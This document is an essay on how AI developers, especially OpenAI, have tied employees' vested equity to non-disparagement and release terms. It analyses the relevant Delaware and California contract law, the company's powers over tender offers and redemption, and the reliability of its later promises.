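# Separating AI Employees' Equity from Limits on What They May Say: Contract and Legislative Designs

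## How vested equity can be made to depend on silence

Companies that develop artificial intelligence pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or contractual units that resemble shares. Employees of a publicly traded company can generally sell the shares they have earned to anyone, but employees of a private company have no public market for theirs and usually need the company's permission to sell. A company that controls this permission, or that keeps a right to take the equity back, can ask for something in exchange, such as that former employees agree never to criticise it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to agree to this. Possible remedies include company promises, terms in equity plans and charters, and statutes. Judging any of them requires knowing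 how equity pay works and at which points a company can interfere with it.

The equity at stake is large relative to what these employees otherwise own. Vox's report of 22 May 2024 found that OpenAI's employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, and Business Insider describes the same bargain across the technology industry, where staff accept lower starting salaries for shares that could later be worth millions. Exact proportions are hard to find, but the company-wide cost gives some idea of scale. Interfax-Ukraine, in *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд*, put OpenAI's stock-based pay at 2.6 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was about 10 billion. This accounting total does not show how any one person's pay was split.

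### Earning equity and selling it

Employees earn equity by staying, a process called vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a personal-finance guide, describes the usual pattern in technology companies, in which nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests gradually over three more years. The most common form of equity is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met conditions such as length of service.

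Employees who leave a job early ordinarily lose their unvested equity, which is pay they have not yet earned. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned over AI safety in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. The trouble at OpenAI concerned vested equity, which employees tend to regard as theirs, like salary they have already earned.

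Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI granted its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on a share of future profits. Staff held them through two holding companies named Aestas. The agreement governing one of them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), set the usual four-year vesting schedule. Its cover carried a warning that the company might never make a profit and was not obliged to. A claim on profits that may never come is worth mainly what a buyer will pay for it, so the chance to sell mattered even more to a PPU holder than to an ordinary shareholder.

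Holders get their chance to sell mostly through tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from many holders at one price for a limited time. At a private company, the buyer does so on terms the company approves. In December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. Fortune (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former employees qualified under an eligibility rule that required them to have received their units more than two years earlier. OpenAI arranged another sale in the summer of 2025 with a slightly different rule. Fortune (2025) reported that it was open to current and former staff who had spent at least two years at the company. Li Jia reported in *IPO前再套现* that a further sale of about $7 billion followed in August 2026.

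Holders who want to sell their equity must wait for the next sale. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued but cannot sell.

A stock-market listing reduces this dependence but doesn't end it immediately. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record offering. Most existing holders must still wait up to 180 days to sell, although The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. OpenAI has put off its own listing and was still raising private money in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion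 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its current and former staff still depend on sales that the company arranges or permits.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and the general release

The same document often contains both a confidentiality agreement (often called an NDA) and a non-disparagement clause. The first forbids a person to reveal the company's non-public information, while the second forbids criticism, even if it rests entirely on public facts. An engineer who publishes the design of an unreleased model breaches the confidentiality agreement even if she only praises the company. If she says in an interview that a safety report on the company's public website is careless, she may breach the non-disparagement clause even though she has revealed no secret.

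The difference matters because a company has an obvious commercial reason for the first promise. It would struggle to operate if staff could take its trade secrets to a competitor. The second promise mostly protects the company's reputation, and a comparable reason for it is much harder to find.

A third kind of document is the general release. The person who signs it gives up legal claims against the company, such as claims for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, commonly in return for severance money. Because a release is a contract, the company can also add other duties to it, including limits on speech. OpenAI included its non-disparagement clause for departing staff in a general release.

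### The OpenAI exit papers

Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's 2023 agreement gave a departing unit holder 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Otherwise, the holder's units, including vested ones, would be reduced to zero as of the departure date, and the holder would have to return any distributions paid on them since then. The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". A recruit who read this line on joining, years before resigning, could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary waiver of claims. The company would choose the wording later, when the employee had years of pay at risk.

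Employees received a letter when they resigned. In the version in OpenAI's exit letter and General Release (2024), the holding company's manager declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" from the last day of work, regardless of what earlier agreements provided. That status started the 60-day period in which anyone with vested units had to sign a release to keep them, a condition the letter repeated plainly.

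The release itself ran to 25 sections. These were the ones that tied equity to speech:

- Section 1 named what the employee would get for signing, which was to keep the units that had already vested. The release offered no severance pay or other new money.
- Section 10 required the employee to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", with exceptions for a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
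- Section 12 restated the duty of confidentiality. The employee could disclose proprietary information only with the written consent of OpenAI's chief operating officer.
- Section 14 barred disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party, if made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The bar extended to statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and equity holders. It had no end date and no exception for true statements.
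- Section 11 gave OpenAI the right, if it established a breach, to recover whatever the employee had received under the release, including the equity, plus its legal fees.

Under Sections 1 and 11 together, an employee could lose the units within 60 days for refusing to sign the release, or even ten years later for speaking critically after signing it. The release still allowed employees to give information to government agencies, though they gave up any money that might come of it, and to exercise rights under federal labour law that no contract can remove. Its text made no such exception for talking to a journalist or writing a critical essay.

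Section 24 added a shorter deadline by making the release void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. It is unclear how this fits with the 60 days in the letter. Presumably the company could have issued a new copy after the seven days, but the release did not require it to. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases, and quoted OpenAI representatives who resisted when departing employees asked for another week or two to find a lawyer. One representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

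One former employee declined to sign the first set of papers and took legal advice. According to Vox, OpenAI no longer mentioned cancelling his units in the later papers, but said that if he did not sign, he would be ineligible for future tender offers and any other company-sponsored chance to sell. He would still own the units but have no way to turn them into money. Asked about this, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox could not establish who had authorised the message to him.

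Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal is the best-known case. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned two years later and refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at approximately $2 million, while other published estimates are as low as about $1.7 million, a range to be expected because the units had no market price. Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure how to value them, but guessed that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also wrote that he had wanted to remain free to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day at work and took on no new duties when he left, so he gave up the money only to avoid promising not to criticise the company.

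Most people in his position appear to have signed. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements to at least 2017 and infers from the pressure to sign that most departing employees did. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. Both dates could be right if OpenAI added the threat to equity after it had begun requiring silence.

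The secrecy term helps explain how the practice could last so long. Piper's first report, of 17 May 2024, described a lifetime ban on criticism and said, in a passage Willison reproduced, that a former employee could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. The published text of section 10 is slightly narrower, covering the agreement's terms and the settlement amount. In practice, a signatory would still have struggled to explain his silence without breaching that section.

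On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published the documents, including the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 with Altman's signatures. Gizmodo took them to suggest that he had known. That suspicion is fair, but chief executives sign long agreements without reading every subsection, so a signature alone doesn't settle the point. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed Altman's account in a court declaration that Fortune (2025) covered the following April. OpenAI had already told former employees, within a week of Piper's first report, that it would not cancel vested units whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

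OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, and these accounts describe no case in which it did. It is also unclear whether a court would have enforced the terms. Neither point does much to reduce the effect on speech, because a person with a week to decide and most of the household's wealth at stake will probably sign and stay silent without finding out whether the company would act.

### The powers a company can hold

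The public argument in 2024 was mostly about cancellation, which means taking vested equity away without paying for it. The Aestas agreement allowed this in two situations. One was a holder's failure to sign the release. The other, under Section 7.5(d), was the holder's removal on certain grounds, which let the company reduce the holder's units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". Vox described this as a power over anyone the company terminated. The text is somewhat narrower, but one of the grounds was a good-faith finding by the company that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and criticism in a national newspaper might well qualify.

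Cancellation is one of six powers that a private company can hold over a former employee, and the 2023 agreement provides a basis for all six.

1. Forced redemption is a compulsory purchase. A departed employee became a mere "Assignee" of the units, and under section 7.8(g) the company could buy out any Assignee at any time, at its sole discretion, for cash equal to fair market value.
2. Exclusion from sales leaves the units in place and keeps the holder out of tender offers. Under section 7.9 the manager decided which holders could take part.
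3. Lower caps or later dates let the holder sell, but less than others or after them. The same section gave the manager control over the number of units, the timing and the price.
4. Refusal of consent blocks a private sale to an outside buyer. Section 7.2 required the company's prior consent to any transfer, direct or indirect. OpenAI maintains a rule of this kind today: its notice *Unauthorized OpenAI Equity Transactions* treats any transfer without written consent as void, pledges included, and warns that unauthorised deals may invalidate the equity itself.
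5. Exclusion from donation rounds stops the holder from giving units to charity in the windows that a company opens for that purpose. The 2023 agreement has no separate rule for gifts in its section on transfers, but a ban on transfers without consent seems broad enough to reach them.

Several of these powers have legitimate uses. A private company may need to limit its number of shareholders for regulatory reasons, and section 7.1 of the Aestas agreement barred transfers that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record. A buyer with a fixed budget cannot take every unit on offer. Abolishing the powers is therefore not a serious option. These legitimate uses also make misuse hard to spot, because a low cap on a holder's sales looks the same on paper if it was set because of the buyer's budget or because the holder wrote a newspaper column.

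Even when a contract bans cancellation, a company can still use vested equity to penalise a former employee, as an invented example shows. Suppose she holds 10,000 vested units priced at 300 dollars each, worth 3 million dollars on paper. Her contract forbids the company to cancel vested units for any reason but contains no other protection. The company arranges a tender offer at 300 dollars in which each eligible holder may sell 2,000 units. She has criticised the company in public, and someone there wants to punish her for it. Each row of the table is a separate possibility, and all the figures are assumptions.

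| What the company does | Units she keeps | Cash she receives | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats her like everyone else | 8,000 | $600,000 | None |
| Excludes her from the sale | 10,000 | $0 | $600,000 in cash now |
| Caps her at 200 units | 9,800 | $60,000 | $540,000 in cash now |
| Makes her wait a year, by which time the price is $200 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 and a year |
| Also refuses consent when an outsider offers $270 each for 5,000 units | 10,000 | $0 | A private sale worth $1,350,000 |
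| Excludes her from a donation round in which she meant to give 1,000 units | 10,000 | $0 from the gift | A $300,000 gift to charity |
| Redeems all her units at $180, a value set under its own documents | 0 | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000, and any later rise |

In each of these rows, the company pays for any unit it takes. It could fully keep its promise and still leave her with no cash for years. Vox made the same point about OpenAI's second threat, noting that the company could exclude a former employee from every future sale and still truthfully say it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

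One might object that losing access to a sale is far milder than losing the units. Delay is not confiscation, and if the company goes public she can eventually sell on the open market like anyone else. There is something to this, and the objection gets stronger as a listing approaches. But a listing may be years off, as OpenAI's postponement shows, and the price can fall in the meantime. The last row is also a problem for the objection, because a company that redeems her units shortly before it goes public removes the very event she was waiting for. (If the redemption price is fair and she wants cash, of course, a forced redemption does her a favour. The harm depends on who sets the price and who picks the moment.)

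### Five questions for any design

The OpenAI papers and the invented holder suggest five things to ask of any arrangement that claims to separate equity from silence.

1. Who can change it? A protection that the company can withdraw on its own is worth little to someone who plans to speak in three years' time. It matters whether an amendment needs the consent of the holders it affects, and whether it can reach units that have already vested.

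2. Who applies it to a particular person? General rules still need somebody to decide that this former employee counts as eligible or that her conduct was "materially adverse". In the Aestas agreement that somebody was the company or its manager. OpenAI GP, LLC held the manager's role, and Altman signed for it.

3. Who can enforce it, and at what cost? Under the 2024 release, disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco. Each side paid half the arbitrator's costs, and the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees. A former employee whose wealth consists of units she cannot sell may be unable to afford that risk, so a right that only she can enforce may go unused.

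4. Does it work before anyone speaks? Kokotajlo had to choose before he knew what he might want to say. A remedy that compensates people after a company has punished them does nothing for those who looked at the terms and kept quiet, and they leave no complaint behind for a court or regulator to find.

5. Does it cover liquidity as well as ownership? A design passes only if it also reaches tender offers, caps, dates, consent to transfers, donation rounds and the price of a forced redemption. OpenAI's own second letter moved from the threat of cancellation to the threat of exclusion as soon as one former employee hired a lawyer.

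## What contract law already allows and forbids

If a company has made no special promise and no whistleblower statute applies, ordinary contract law decides what the company can do with a critic's vested equity. Delaware and California law matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law will often govern the equity itself, but both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and many of the holders live and work in California. Delaware courts are reluctant to disturb a signed agreement. California gives employees more protection, but mostly for their wages and their freedom to change jobs.

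### Forfeiture for competing

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a company may take back vested equity because the holder criticised the company. The closest rulings concern people who went to work for a competitor.

The central case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm organised as a limited partnership, paid departing partners part of what it owed them in four yearly instalments. It made each payment only if the partner had not started competing before the payment fell due. Six partners left in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. Cantor withheld sums ranging from just under $100,000 to over $5 million.

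The partners won without a trial in the lower court, the Delaware Court of Chancery. *Ainslie, Brad, et al. v. Cantor Fitzgerald LP* distinguished between the partners' promises not to compete, which lasted one or two years and which Cantor could enforce with injunctions and damages, and Cantor's right to withhold money, which lasted four years. The judge reviewed both for reasonableness, as courts do with ordinary non-compete clauses, and found both too broad.

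The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that not competing was a condition of Cantor's duty to pay. A partner who competed had failed to qualify for the money, so the rules against contractual penalties, which cover sums due for breaking a promise, did not apply. The condition also left partners free to work. Courts review non-compete clauses because they can destroy a person's livelihood. The court thought that concern was much weaker here and was outweighed by the state's policy of enforcing contracts as written. It left exceptions for "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

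The court based part of its reasoning on Delaware's partnership statute, which allows partnership agreements to impose penalties and forfeitures that would be unenforceable in an ordinary commercial contract. It noted that the state's limited liability company statute has a matching rule. OpenAI's staff held their units through limited liability companies.

In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) made it unlikely that the ruling covers only wealthy partners. Rutledge managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a base salary of $109,000. Over the years he had received restricted stock units under agreements that applied if he competed within nine months of leaving. He would then have to forfeit the units or, if he had sold the shares, repay the proceeds. He resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of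 thousands of dollars.

The court held that the *Ainslie* rule applies beyond partnerships and that taking money back is no different from withholding it. Under what it called the employee choice doctrine, an employee who resigns may compete or keep the benefit, and the law holds her to her choice. Seitz left open whether the doctrine applies when a repayment requirement lasts so long and is so ruinous that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked Delaware for guidance, then accepted that courts could not review LKQ's forfeiture terms for reasonableness.

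Forfeiting equity does not necessarily release an employee from the promises made in exchange for it. Alan Doorly, an executive at the fire-safety company North American Fire, received 300,000 units in February 2022 in exchange for accepting limits on using confidential information and recruiting colleagues, according to the law firm Ogletree. The company dismissed him for cause in December 2023. Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined* explains that the dismissal automatically cancelled all his units, including the vested ones. In March 2025, the Court of Chancery dismissed the company's suit over his promises because a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side must give something, and Doorly no longer had the units, which were all he had received.

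A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Rules Restrictive Covenants Survive Forfeiture* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that ruling less than a year later, on 3 February 2026, because courts assess consideration as of when the parties made the contract, not when one of them sues. Doorly can still raise other defences. But someone who accepts new units in return for a promise not to disparage the company could lose the units for breaking the promise and still be bound by it.

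### What "sole and absolute discretion" does

The outcomes of the Delaware cases so far depended on events that the contract described. Many of the powers over liquidity depend instead on a decision that the contract may leave to the company's "sole and absolute discretion". The main legal check on such a decision is the implied covenant of good faith, the unwritten duty not to use a contractual power arbitrarily or in bad faith.

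The implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing fills gaps in a contract but cannot contradict its express terms. If an agreement lets the manager decide who may sell but sets no standard for the decision, a court can require the manager to decide honestly. Adding the words "sole discretion" lowers the standard, so the manager need not consult the holder, give her interests any weight or reach a result that a judge would call reasonable. Those words do not ordinarily permit bad faith, however. Delaware's statute on limited liability companies lets an agreement remove almost every other duty, but not the covenant. The Delaware Supreme Court (2022) applied the covenant in *Baldwin v. New Wood Resources*, where a company had to determine whether a person was entitled to have it cover his costs. The court held that the company had to make that determination in good faith, even though the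 agreement did not say so.

Careful drafting can leave less room for the implied covenant of good faith. In *Miller v. HCP* (2018), the agreement gave a company's board sole discretion over how to sell the business, as long as the buyer was independent. Minority holders complained that a quick private sale had left them with very little. The Court of Chancery found no gap in the agreement for the covenant to fill, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

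In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court let a company use an express right to buy back shares even though the timing hurt the shareholders. Retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had two years in which they could make the company buy their shares at book value. After that, the company could buy the shares at book value whenever it chose. It bought out two of the officers shortly before it sold its government business to the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, at a price that made each remaining share worth several times as much. The court upheld the dismissal of their claim by a vote of three to two. The majority reasoned that the company had used a right it had bargained for, and declined to add a limit that the officers had failed to negotiate.

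Justice Jacobs, joined by Justice Berger, dissented. On the facts alleged, he thought redeeming the shares at that time did not benefit the company and only transferred money from the retired officers to the remaining stockholders. He would have let the case proceed because he thought it reasonable to infer that the parties would have prohibited this if they had discussed it at the start.

The dissent's test, whether the company had a business reason, is more useful when a company buys out a critic just before a listing. Under the majority's approach, the critic would have to distinguish her case from *Nemec*. She could argue that nobody in *Nemec* claimed the company had chosen whom to redeem because of what they had said, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough. The company may answer that protecting its reputation is itself a business reason, and an agreement that mentions "materially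 adverse" conduct supports that answer.

### Does the reasoning reach criticism?

Under the Cantor agreement, departing partners promised not to disparage the firm to the media, and they would lose the same deferred payments for breaking that promise as for competing. The managing partner decided whether a breach had occurred, in good faith but at its "sole and absolute discretion", and its decision was final. The six partners in the case had competed, so the Delaware Supreme Court decided it on that ground and did not rule on disparagement. Whether a firm can withhold payments over criticism therefore has to be inferred from the court's reasoning.

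Delaware courts' respect for signed contracts applies to limits on speech as much as to limits on competition. A court sets a contract aside only for a public interest stronger than freedom of contract, and in *Ainslie* the court repeated an earlier warning that judges should not find such interests lightly. The First Amendment does not directly supply one, because it restrains governments, not private employers. Statutes that protect reports to public agencies might supply one, but they rarely cover newspaper interviews.

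Whether a term is a condition or a penalty depends on how it is drafted. A grant stating from the outset that deferred units would lapse if the holder disparaged the company would fit *Ainslie* fairly well. In OpenAI's exit release, the employee instead promised not to disparage, and the company could recover the equity and damages if the employee broke that promise. This looks more like a penalty, which courts do examine. The difference is not decisive, because the agreements in *Ainslie* and *LKQ* also allowed injunctions, although neither company obtained one.

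The idea of a free and informed choice applies poorly to employees who criticize the company. A broker who moves to a competitor can compare the new job's pay with the money he will lose, and the court remarked that competing is often highly lucrative. A critic usually earns nothing by speaking and cannot tell in advance which remark the company will call derogatory. The employee choice doctrine also assumes that the employee resigned, so a dismissed critic could argue that it does not cover her.

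The court's view of the public interest is also hard to extend to forfeitures for criticizing a company. The court reasoned that a forfeiture, unlike a ban on competing, does not deprive the public of the employee's services. But if a forfeiture keeps a critic quiet, the public loses the criticism, which may concern safety. A company would reply that some employees turn down a competitor's offer to keep their money, that the public loses their services too, and that the court accepted this loss. That reply is partly persuasive, but Delaware judges have never had to weigh the loss of information about a dangerous product against a company's wish to protect its reputation.

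A company may be able to use a forfeiture term against a critic even if the term doesn't mention criticism. The term in *LKQ* also covered working for any business "otherwise prejudicial to or in conflict with the interests of the Company". If a researcher left an AI company for a campaigning organisation, the company might use similar wording against her and present the dispute as one about her new job.

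A Delaware court would probably enforce a clear disparagement condition in the original grant to a well-paid researcher who resigned. It would have more difficulty enforcing a promise of silence added as the researcher was leaving.

### Wages, work and speech in California

California law focuses instead on preventing employers from taking back earned pay, but the employer won the leading case on equity, *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). A stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay as restricted shares at a discount. Under the plan, anyone who resigned within two years would lose the shares and the pay used to buy them. He resigned early and claimed unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court agreed that restricted stock was a form of wages but held that he had not yet earned it, because he had accepted a plan that required him to stay.

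The reasoning favors companies while equity is unvested and may favor employees once it has vested. An employee who has completed the service required for her shares to vest can argue that she has earned them and that any later forfeiture takes away her wages. California's Labor Code also forbids employers to demand a release of claims before paying wages due. If that rule applied to vested units, the OpenAI exit papers would look legally very doubtful.

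One difficulty is that a company can say the original grant required a release as well as service, so the employee had not fully earned the units until she signed. Another is that not all equity counts as wages. A California appeal court refused to treat stock options as wages in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), and it is unclear how a court would classify a unit that carries a claim on future profits.

California limits restraints on competition much more strictly than Delaware does. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids, with narrow exceptions, any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the California Supreme Court applied the section to the forfeiture of a former employee's pension for joining a competitor. The Delaware Supreme Court cited *Muggill* as one of the decisions that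 treat a forfeiture like a ban on competing, but chose to follow other states. A term like Rutledge's would therefore probably be void under California law.

California's ban on noncompetes, section 16600, does not automatically void promises of silence, because most people who criticise a former employer are not doing so as part of their job. Someone whose new job is to publicly evaluate or report on AI companies has a better argument that such a promise is void, since agreeing not to disparage a major developer could make the work impossible, but this would be a novel use of the statute.

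A company might try to avoid California law by writing Delaware law and Delaware courts into the contract. Section 925 of the California Labor Code limits this for agreements made since 2017. It lets an employee who mainly lives and works in California cancel a term, imposed as a condition of employment, that would send a California dispute to another state or deprive her of California law's protection. She loses this right if her own lawyer represented her in negotiating the term. A company can also argue that accepting equity was optional, or that the rules attached to its units are internal matters governed by the law of the state where it is organised.

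OpenAI's 2024 release avoided some of the dispute over which state's law applies, because section 23 specified California law. But separate agreements governed the cancellation of units, so a single departure could raise questions under two states' laws.

### Did the release give the employee anything?

The employee's best contractual objection to the exit papers is that OpenAI paid for her silence with units she already owned. Under California's Civil Code, a benefit counts as consideration only if the recipient was not already entitled to it. If the units were hers without conditions, she received no consideration for her promise and could treat it as unenforceable.

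The company can reply that the employee held units that would lapse unless she signed, so keeping them was a real benefit. According to OpenAI's exit letter, section 4 of the unit grants already required a release within 60 days. The *Ainslie* litigation gives this argument some support. Cantor withheld an initial payment from Brad Ainslie because he would not sign a release of claims, and the Court of Chancery ruled for the firm on that point, a ruling he did not appeal.

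A requirement to release claims does not obviously oblige an employee to stop criticising the company. If the grant entitled OpenAI only to an ordinary release, an employee who offered to sign one had done enough to keep her units, and she received nothing more in exchange for promising silence. The company would then rely on the clause that made the release's form and substance subject to its approval. Read literally, that clause would also let it demand unrelated terms, such as a year of unpaid work. A court could use the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing to limit the company to terms a recruit would have expected when she joined. This seems the better reading, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

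*Doorly* may help an employee who signs an exit release, even though the executive in that case lost. He received new units when he made his promises. If courts must look at the moment of signing, they should also ask what the employee receives at that moment. OpenAI's release listed only units that had already vested.

Even a successful objection might not undo the whole release. California law lets a person give up existing claims in writing without receiving anything new in return, but a new promise not to disparage still needs consideration. The release also provided that if one term proved invalid, the rest would stand. An employee could therefore regain her freedom to speak and still lose her right to sue over how the company had treated her. The claims she gave up expressly included those for breach of the implied covenant arising from earlier conduct.

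### Arbitration

She would probably have to make these arguments in private, under the release's arbitration clause. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and courts seldom overturn an arbitrator's decision merely because of a legal mistake. An arbitrator's ruling that one company's disparagement term was void would not bind the next arbitrator, and other employees might never hear of it.

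In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer who requires arbitration as a condition of employment cannot make the employee pay costs she would not face in court, at least when she brings statutory claims that cannot be waived by contract. OpenAI's equal split of the arbitrator's costs could be challenged under that rule in some cases, but the rule may not cover an ordinary contract claim about units.

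The clause also let either side ask a court for an injunction, though a company is more likely to need an urgent order, for instance to stop an interview before publication. An employee who refused to sign the release would not be bound by its arbitration clause, but she may have signed another when she was hired.

### What a former employee could count on

In another version of the example, the hypothetical former employee with 10,000 vested units has a contract that does not ban their cancellation. She asks a lawyer what to expect if she criticises the company.

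The lawyer could tell her with some confidence that refusing to sign a new release creates no new duty of silence, though her existing confidentiality agreement still applies. If she lives and works in California, a term that punishes her for joining a competitor is probably void, and she has a good chance of keeping the protection of California law unless a lawyer helped her negotiate a contract that gave it up. She can also hold the company to its own procedures. Honigman's *Delaware Turns Away from Contractarianism* describes a case in which the Delaware Supreme Court found it reasonably conceivable that Sonova had failed to meet a contract's notice requirements, because it had sent no written evidence and had allegedly missed a 30-day deadline.

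She might lose the units if her original grant clearly made them conditional on her signing a release or not disparaging the company. A Delaware court would probably not consider whether the bargain was fair, and courts have not tested her argument that she had already earned the units as wages on equity like hers. After *Nemec*, she might also be unable to stop the company from redeeming the units at the contract price shortly before a listing.

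Her position is weakest if the company lets her keep her units but omits her from the next tender offer. Unless some document gives her a right to take part, she can rely only on the implied covenant, and she must prove why the company left her out. An internal email that linked the decision to her newspaper article would give her a serious claim. Without one, the company could point to the buyer's limited budget, and she would have to ask an arbitrator to infer a motive from who was included and who was not.

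## Company promises not to use their powers

When a contract gives a company a power that alarms its staff, the company's fastest response is to promise not to use it. Such a promise leaves the power in the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made promises of this kind about limits on what former employees may say. Only OpenAI had tied those limits to vested equity, so it had to make promises about the equity too.

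### OpenAI's memo of May 2024

OpenAI made its promise in a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024, six days after Piper's first report. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area, OpenAI addressed the memo to each former employee and shared it with current staff. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told the recipient to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause to keep vested units. OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed.

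The words "has not canceled" are a claim about the past that matches what Altman had already written and gives a former employee nothing to enforce. The company makes a broad promise with "will not cancel", since the quoted sentence has no end date and no exception, even for someone who steals from the company. But the promise does not cover exclusion from sales or forced redemption.

There is also some doubt about who made the promise. The power to cancel came from the Aestas agreement. Since an OpenAI entity managed Aestas, the promise probably worked in practice, but a careful lawyer would have wanted Aestas to sign as well.

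CNBC reported two slightly different commitments on speech. In the memo, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms, or non-solicitation terms, which typically forbid a person to recruit former colleagues. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI would "release" former employees from their existing non-disparagement duties and remove the clause from its standard departure papers. A release ends the duty, but if OpenAI only declines to enforce it, the person still owes it and OpenAI may later decide to enforce it.

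The spokesperson made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI could have released these employees from their promises while keeping its own. One can defend the exception because each side gave its promise in exchange for the other's. But mutual clauses are probably most common among senior people who had lawyers, and those people may know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees, which suggests that some were still barred from criticising the company.

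A month later, OpenAI promised not to enforce any provision "that forces equity redemption at fair market value" and said it "will revise our documents to reflect the same". It made the promise in a document shared through its equity administration software, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, a copy of a June 2024 CNBC report. The document also relaxed OpenAI's rules on who could sell in tender offers, but did not settle whether former employees could join donation rounds.

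CNBC had reported the restrictions on share sales earlier that month. In both May and June, OpenAI gave up powers that journalists had just described. This is an understandable way to handle a crisis, but the resulting promises are likely to leave out any power that nobody has noticed.

The commitment to revise the documents potentially protected holders more than the commitment not to enforce them, because a revision could remove the power altogether. But CNBC reported only an intention to revise, which does not itself change a contract. A holder would have to obtain the agreement governing her units to check whether it still contained the redemption clause.

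OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which converted the PPUs, makes this harder. The May promise concerned "Vested Units", a term from the old structure. A former employee could argue that OpenAI plainly meant to reassure people about pay they had earned, whatever form it later took, and that the spokesperson had referred more generally to "vested equity". The company could answer that the promise ended with the units. The outcome would depend on the terms of the conversion and on the documents that now govern her equity. If those documents give the company a new power to cancel or redeem it, she would be relying on an old memo against a newer contract, and contracts often state that they replace all earlier understandings.

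### Policy, waiver, reliance and amendment

How much a company's promise protects a former employee depends largely on what kind of legal act the promise is. Suppose the hypothetical former employee with 10,000 vested units has signed a non-disparagement clause, and the company then announces that it will not enforce the clause.

The announcement may be only a policy, a statement of how the company currently intends to behave, which the company can normally replace. California courts have let employers end open-ended employment policies on reasonable notice, as long as vested benefits were left intact. An employee could therefore argue that her equity units are protected, but she would struggle to show that the company's tolerance of criticism is a vested benefit.

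The announcement may also be a waiver, where the company knowingly gives up a right under the contract. She does not need to pay for a waiver or sign anything. But a company can usually withdraw one for the future by giving reasonable notice, and under many contracts a waiver counts only if it is in writing and signed. If the company withdrew its waiver after a year, the articles she had already published during that year should be safe, but anything she published afterwards would not be.

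An employee is in a stronger position if she has relied on the company's promise. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, an American court can enforce a promise given for nothing in return if the promise was clear, the company should have expected her to act on it, and she reasonably did so and was worse off as a result. If she read a memo containing the promise, gave an interview she would otherwise have refused, and then lost her units, she would have a serious claim. The court could still award her less than the units' full value if it thought fairness required no more. English courts use the doctrine mostly as a defence, so she could invoke the promise if the company sued her but could not ordinarily sue on it.

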